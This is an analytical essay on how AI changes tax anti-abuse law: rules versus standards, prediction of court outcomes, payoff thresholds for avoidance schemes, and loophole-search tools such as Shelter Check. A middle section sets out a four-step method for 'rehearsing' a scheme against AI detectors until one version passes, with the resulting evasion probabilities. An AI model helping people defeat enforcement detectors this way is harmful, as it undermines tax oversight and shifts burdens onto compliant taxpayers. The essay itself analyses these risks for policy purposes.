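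This makes it very hard for outsiders to study the results of planning tools. Suppose advisers used AI to design 100 arrangements and the IRS challenged three. Court records might eventually show what was wrong with them. The other 97 could be lawful planning, abusive schemes that nobody examined, or a mixture, and the tax returns alone would not show which.

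## Whether open-ended anti-abuse standards favour enforcers or avoiders

Anti-abuse law is worded so broadly that advisers have to guess how the government will enforce it. That vagueness might deter people from trying a scheme, or it might give them room to argue for one. Legal scholars have debated for decades whether laws should be precise or open-ended, largely by comparing costs, and AI is changing several of those costs for both enforcers and avoiders.

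### When a law gets its content

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. A law that denied a deduction for losses on any asset held for less than 30 days would be a rule. Section 7701(o) sets a standard, because a court decides only after a transaction whether it changed the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way".

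Rules typically take more work to create, since lawmakers must settle the answers in advance. Standards take more work to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for those who later judge them. Kaplow adds that when people can easily find out what a rule means for them, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided later. He also separates the timing of that decision from complexity, since both rules and standards can be simple or detailed.

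In simplified form, a rule is the cheaper choice if the government expects to apply the law more than *n* times, where

n = (R − S) / (s − r)

AI does not necessarily favour standards on cost, because it can make rules cheaper to write as well as standards cheaper to apply. Suppose a rule costs $1,000,000 to write and $100 to apply each time, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $1,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper overall after 1,000 uses. If AI cut the cost of applying the standard to $190, the rule would be cheaper only after 10,000 uses, so standards would suit much more of the law. But if AI also cut the cost of writing the rule to $190,000, the threshold would return to 1,000 uses.

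This kind of reasoning suggests leaving rare transactions out of a rule, because covering them costs more than it saves. David Weisbach's 1999 article *Formalism in the Tax Law* explained that this fails in tax because taxpayers seek out any rare transaction that a rule taxes too lightly, and it stops being rare. A legislature that relies only on rules therefore has to keep adding more. If it also has an anti-abuse standard, it can keep the rules simple and leave unusual cases to the courts.

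Enforcers also have an advantage even without AI, because the standard works mostly in one direction. The government may argue that a payment labelled as a purchase of shares was really a dividend, but a taxpayer who called it a dividend usually can't claim later that it was really a purchase.

### What cheap prediction changes

If people could use a computer to predict how a court would apply a standard, the standard would be much less uncertain. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that technology will replace both rules and standards with "micro-directives". Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a catalogue of simple commands covering every situation. Someone facing a legal choice would receive the command that applied, which would be as clear as a rule and as well fitted to the circumstances as a standard.

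Alarie (2018), in *Turning Standards into Rules Part 1*, describes how machine learning can predict the outcomes of new tax cases from patterns in the facts and outcomes of past ones. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that because uncertainty is the main drawback of standards, better prediction should lead lawmakers to use more of them.

Fagan and Levmore (2019) also favour standards, but because they doubt the predictions. They do not expect AI to outperform people in law, because large data sets are rare there. They also warn about reversal paradoxes, in which a pattern in the whole data set reverses within each part of it. The invented figures below show how often taxpayers won in court, depending on whether they had paid for an outside valuation.

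| | With a valuation | Without a valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Small deals | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Large deals | 27 of 90 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| All deals | 36 of 100 (36%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

Taxpayers who obtain a valuation win more often, both in small deals and in large ones. But large, aggressive deals lose more often and their owners nearly always buy a valuation, so a program that ignored size would treat a valuation as a bad sign. Current language models can read the opinions themselves, so they are probably less prone to this error than programs trained on tables of features. They still have few economic substance decisions to learn from, partly because the IRS seldom used the doctrine for a decade.

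Even if predictions were perfect, a taxpayer who can ask whether a scheme is lawful could change one detail and ask again until the answer is yes. A micro-directive for economic substance would therefore have the same weakness as an ordinary rule, because people could find its exact limits. This problem does not arise on the roads, where most drivers want to obey a traffic light. One proposed compromise is for the government to fix its directive in advance but reveal it only after taxpayers have acted. This prevents the government from changing its mind later, but leaves honest taxpayers as uncertain as before.

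*A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* compares most efforts to turn law into code with the failed attempts to replace all standards with rules, because code removes the ambiguity and flexibility that legal language often needs. Eliot (2020) accepts the idea of micro-directives but lists ways they could prove brittle.

### The case that standards favour enforcers

Enforcers benefit from an open-ended standard because they do not have to amend it for each new scheme. In SocioHack, patching loopholes one at a time did not stop the trained model from finding others. Changing a detail may get a scheme around a specific rule, but the new version may still fail a test of economic substance because it may have no more substance than the old one.

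However, courts gradually turn a standard into something closer to a set of rules. Advisers learn from each decision which facts mattered, and *Summa Holdings* is an example of a tax-motivated structure that a court upheld. They can also use the threshold in *Patel* to argue that the doctrine does not apply at all. But enforcers have the better argument on this point, because courts can extend a precedent to cover a new variant as well as narrow it to exclude one. A court that regrets an earlier ruling can often distinguish it on the facts, whereas a legislature that leaves a gap in a rule has to pass another law.

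They also claim that AI makes case-by-case review cheap. Applying a standard requires somebody to read the file, and tax authorities have never been able to afford that for more than a small share of returns. A model can read thousands of pages for a few dollars.

Reading is only part of the work, though. The agency also has to obtain the documents, decide to bring the case and defend its decision in court. In the economic substance cases that IRS agents did notice, the main obstacle seems to have come later. Taxpayers can also use the same models to answer an audit, which offsets some of the agency's advantage. Defenders of AI review can plausibly reply that it still improves the choice of cases, so a fixed number of auditors will win more of them, but this is a smaller claim than the original one.

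### The case that standards favour avoiders

Avoiders act first, so they can choose a transaction's structure, timing and documents with an audit in mind. However, they cannot change the transaction once they have filed a return, and the IRS usually has three years to demand more tax. It could examine a 2026 return with a 2029 model that the scheme's designer had no chance to test the scheme against. The IRS's advantage from acting later grows as models improve, and it is larger under a standard, because the IRS can raise arguments that nobody had thought of when the taxpayer acted. The IRS gains this advantage only if it goes back to old returns.

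Avoiders also have an advantage because only they know why they set up a company or whether they ever meant it to do business. The government can demand their records, and in most tax disputes the taxpayer has to prove the IRS wrong. AI also makes it easier to find a damaging message among many harmless ones. In *Patel*, for example, the assistant's request for the maximum payment was a single piece of correspondence. But an agency usually demands records only after it has become suspicious, and an adviser could have a model check every draft email for sentences that would look bad in an audit. AI is therefore likely to help agencies catch careless taxpayers while making careful ones harder to catch.

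The most distinctive advantage is rehearsal, in which the avoider tests an arrangement against a prediction of what the enforcer will do. *Corporate Shams* examines more than a century of court opinions on corporate tax abuse and argues that together they show where legal planning turns into abuse. Its authors point out that lawyers for the government and for companies can both exploit the results. With a language model, an adviser could rehearse in four steps:

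1. Ask a model, or several, whether the arrangement is abusive and why.
2. Change whatever attracted the most suspicion.
3. Repeat with many versions.
4. Use the version that the models find least suspicious.

This can ruin a detector that performs well on ordinary cases. Suppose a tax authority's model catches 95% of abusive arrangements, and an avoider tests different versions against an exact copy of it. If each version independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of *N* versions passes is

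1 − 0.95ᴺ

This comes to about 51% for 14 versions and 92% for 50. Real versions would resemble each other, so the chance would rise more slowly, but recall measured on unrehearsed schemes would still overstate recall on rehearsed ones.

An avoider would rarely have an exact copy of the agency's model, and a version that got past one model might not get past another. The agency could also choose some returns at random, which rehearsal cannot influence. A deeper objection is that rehearsal is harmless if the model judges substance well, because the avoider could satisfy it only by changing what the arrangement does. If Gregory had learned from such a model that Averill's lack of business gave the scheme away, she could have passed by running a real business through Averill, with real costs and risks, which is close to what the law requires. But if the model relied on wording, she could have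 passed by writing minutes about Averill's business plans.

The danger depends on whether models follow the facts of an arrangement or its labels. No published experiment has tested this directly. Even if a model follows the facts, an avoider will look for the cheapest change that gets the arrangement past it, and adding a token business may be enough.

Avoiders have an advantage because they need only one scheme that works, while enforcers have to stop them all. This advantage is largest under rules, where everybody can use the same gap until the legislature closes it. Under a standard, a scheme that gets one taxpayer past an audit does not protect anyone else, and an agency that finds one copy can look for the rest. AI weakens the agency's position by making it cheap to design a different scheme for each client, so that finding one no longer helps the agency find the others. Courts could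 still apply the same standard to all of them, but somebody would have to find each one first.

### When a scheme stops paying

A small model shows how these advantages combine. Suppose a scheme saves 100 in tax and costs a fee. If the IRS detects it and a court strikes it down, the taxpayer has to pay the 100 after all, plus a penalty. The expected gain is

G = T − F − p(1 + k)T

where T is the tax saved, F is the fee, k is the penalty rate and p is the combined probability of detection and defeat. If d is the chance that the IRS detects the scheme and w is the chance that it then wins, p = dw. The scheme stops paying when p rises above

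p* = (T − F) / ((1 + k)T)

Under section 6662, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code*, the penalty is normally 20% of the underpayment when the government disallows a tax benefit because the transaction lacks economic substance. It rises to 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the relevant facts in the return or an attached statement. The table shows the combined probability at which the scheme stops being profitable.

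| Fee | Undisclosed scheme, 40% penalty | Disclosed scheme, 20% penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 82.5% |

If AI reduces the fee from 20 to 1, an undisclosed scheme remains worthwhile until the combined probability reaches 70.7%. AI can also make detection more likely. The next table gives the expected gain from an undisclosed scheme when the government wins 80% of the cases it brings.

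| Chance of detection | Combined probability | Gain with a fee of 20 | Gain with a fee of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 68.8 | 87.8 |
| 50% | 40% | 24.0 | 43.0 |
| 75% | 60% | −4.0 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 72% | −20.8 | −1.8 |

The expensive scheme stops being profitable when detection reaches about 71%, and the cheap one when it reaches 88%, so detection would have to rise by 17 percentage points to cancel the effect of the lower fee. An agency that used AI to raise detection from 10% to 50% would recover much more tax, but both schemes would still be profitable.

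Detection also can't make up for a weak legal case. If the government wins less than 70.7% of the time, the cheap undisclosed scheme pays even if the IRS finds every example. An adviser who uses AI to improve the legal argument may therefore gain more than one who uses it to hide the scheme. Unclear doctrine also hurts enforcers, because doubts about when it is "relevant" reduce the government's chance of winning.

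At a 10% chance of detection, the fee makes little difference to someone saving 100, because the scheme is very profitable either way. It matters more for people with less to save. If the fee does not depend on the amount saved and the other figures stay the same, cutting it from 20 to 1 lowers the saving needed to make the scheme worthwhile from about 22.5 to about 1.1. If schemes become cheap to design, much smaller taxpayers could therefore use elaborate avoidance, and the agency would have far more cases to examine, each worth less.

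Higher penalties could substitute for better detection only if they were very large. With a 10% chance of detection and an 80% chance of defeat, the penalty would have to be 900% to make the expensive scheme unprofitable, and nearly 1,140% for the cheap one. Penalties that large would be indefensible while courts still dispute the scope of the test.

The lower penalty for disclosure is also a weak incentive to disclose when audits are rare. Disclosure reduces the cost of losing from 140 to 120, so it pays only if it raises the chance of detection by less than a sixth, for example from 10% to no more than about 11.7%. But if the IRS would find more than about 86% of undisclosed schemes anyway, disclosing is cheaper even if it guarantees an audit.

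The model leaves out interest, legal costs and damage to a company's reputation, which all make schemes less attractive. It also assumes that taxpayers care only about the average result. A cautious taxpayer would be deterred at a lower threshold, and one who expected to settle for part of the tax might be deterred only at a higher one. The exact thresholds matter less than the fact that they are high, because nothing suggests that the IRS detects and defeats anywhere near 57% of such schemes.

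### Searching for loopholes before taxpayers find them

Governments could instead remove schemes before anyone uses them. Van Durme and colleagues proposed Shelter Check for this purpose in December 2022. It would search the law itself for combinations of provisions that reduce tax. They contrasted it with the usual approach of feeding tax returns into a model to find suspicious patterns, which works only after taxpayers have filed, sometimes years after they first used a strategy.

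A system that searches for avoidance schemes would come in two versions. One would check a draft statute, regulation or court opinion against existing law before it took effect. In Route Fifty's *AI project targets hidden tax shelters*, Holzenberger describes a drafter telling the computer what a bill will contain and getting back the ways people might use it. The other version would search the law already in force, which is much harder because it requires far more comparisons. With 100,000 legal authorities, checking a new one against each of the others takes about 100,000 comparisons, while checking every existing pair takes nearly five billion. Many schemes combine more than two authorities, and finding those would take even more.

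One of their examples shows how a harmless-looking ruling can become a loophole. In 1974 the IRS ruled on a company that had exchanged its own stock for stock in another company. It decided that the first company's basis in the stock it received was zero. A low basis normally hurts a taxpayer, because it means a larger taxable gain on a later sale. Decades later, the accounting firm PwC used the ruling for American companies with cash in foreign subsidiaries:

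1. The American parent set up a new American subsidiary.
2. The foreign subsidiary gave the new company its own stock and the cash, and received stock in the new company.
3. PwC argued that, under the 1974 ruling, the foreign subsidiary's basis in that stock was zero.
4. The tax on foreign subsidiaries' investments in American property depended on the basis of the property, so the tax was zero too.

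The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006. A search in 1974 might have shown the agency that it needed to add a sentence limiting the ruling to exchanges that involved only stock.

Van Durme and colleagues wanted the tool to find both abuse and lawful tax planning, which anti-abuse standards do not reach. The government lost *Summa Holdings*, and in the payoff model a scheme that courts always uphold is profitable however often it is detected. Only Congress could have stopped the scheme in *Summa Holdings*, perhaps by barring the retirement accounts from owning the export companies when it created the accounts in 1997.

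Private firms might use AI to find tax loopholes before the government does. A loophole the government finds stays open until there is agreement to change the law, while a firm can sell a strategy as soon as it finds one. Large advisers can also afford the computing more easily than academics or the IRS. Van Durme and colleagues warned of a "silent hit to the treasury". In Fox Business' *The AI race to find tax loopholes is on*, Blair-Stanek worried that the large accounting firms might already be building such tools without anyone knowing, and suggested that tax receipts from large companies and the very wealthy might start to fall. Many things affect those receipts, so the government might not recognise the cause.

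They proposed requiring taxpayers to report strategies that they or their advisers found using AI tools unavailable to the general public. American law already makes some transactions reportable because of how an adviser sold them. One category covers advice that the client must keep confidential, and another covers promises to refund part of the fee if the IRS successfully challenges the strategy. In the payoff model, if the adviser returned the whole fee of 20 after a defeat, the undisclosed scheme would remain profitable up to a combined probability of 66.7% instead of 57.1%.

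Reporting would directly raise the chance of detection, and failing to report can increase the penalty. According to Tax Notes, the separate penalty for reportable avoidance transactions rises from 20% to 30% when the taxpayer does not disclose them properly. *Tax Notes' Sec. 6664 Definitions and special rules* sets out a defence for taxpayers who acted in good faith with reasonable cause, but the defence does not cover transactions without economic substance. Even certain detection may not be enough to deter avoidance, because a disclosed scheme with a fee of 1 still has an expected gain of 3 if the government wins 80% of the time.

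The larger difficulty is the exemption for public tools. It made sense in 2022, when the researchers wanted to avoid covering everyone who used a legal database or a spreadsheet, and expected the dangerous system to be private. But Blair-Stanek and colleagues later obtained the new straddle strategy from a public, general-purpose OpenAI model, so the proposed category would not have covered it. A firm might also build a private search program around a public model, and the proposal does not settle whether that counts as a public tool.

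Removing the exemption could instead give the IRS more reports than it could read, because advisers now use AI for so much of their work. The category would probably work better if it were defined by features of the strategy, such as a large tax saving with little change in the taxpayer's pre-tax position. Advisers would design around that definition, as they do with any rule, but the IRS would not have to prove which software had produced the idea.

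### Notice, consistency and a model's verdict

A tougher standard also affects people who are trying to comply. They have to predict what a court will decide later, and under the economic substance penalty an honest mistake is no defence. An agency could give them better notice by publishing its model, but then avoiders could test their schemes on it. As a compromise, the agency could let a named taxpayer ask about one fully described transaction and rely on the answer. It could keep a record of each question, so it would notice someone who submitted fifty versions of the same scheme.

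Consistency is a better argument for using models. Jonathan Choi's *The substantive canons of tax law* describes how courts traditionally framed anti-abuse doctrines as lists of factors about the taxpayer's case, without reference to the tax statute at issue. Some judges considered the statute anyway, which led to inconsistent decisions. A single model with fixed instructions could treat similar cases more consistently. But it would also repeat any mistake in every case, whereas a mistaken judge affects only some taxpayers.

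Choi would treat the doctrines as presumptions that a statute's text or purpose can rebut. This would give a model a more precise question too. For *Summa Holdings*, the question would be whether Congress's decision to create both tax-favoured structures was enough to rebut the presumption of abuse.

Consistent treatment also depends on who can afford to prepare. A multinational company can test hundreds of versions of a transaction on the model before filing, but a small business owner may learn how the model treats a transaction only when the IRS challenges it. *The Death of Law?* (Endicott and Yeung, 2021) raises a broader concern about replacing general laws with norms that a computer tailors to each person. Everyone governed by a general law can read and criticise it, but someone who receives an individual command cannot easily find out whether the government has told a competitor the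 same thing.

The model's score could gradually replace the legal test of economic substance in practice, without anyone deciding that it should. An agency might begin by using the score to choose audits. Busy examiners might then treat a high score as evidence of abuse, while advisers designed arrangements to score low. If both sides settled most disputes according to the score, courts would decide fewer cases, leaving fewer new decisions for training future models.

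In *Gregory*, the Board of Tax Appeals accepted the taxpayer's literal reading of the statute, and the courts developed the modern doctrine because the government appealed. If both sides had relied on a model that correctly predicted the Board's decision, they might have settled on those terms, without an appeal. To keep the legal question open, an agency would have to base each challenge on stated facts and legal reasons that the taxpayer could contest, and give the model's score no weight in court. It would also need to litigate some cases that its model predicted it would lose.
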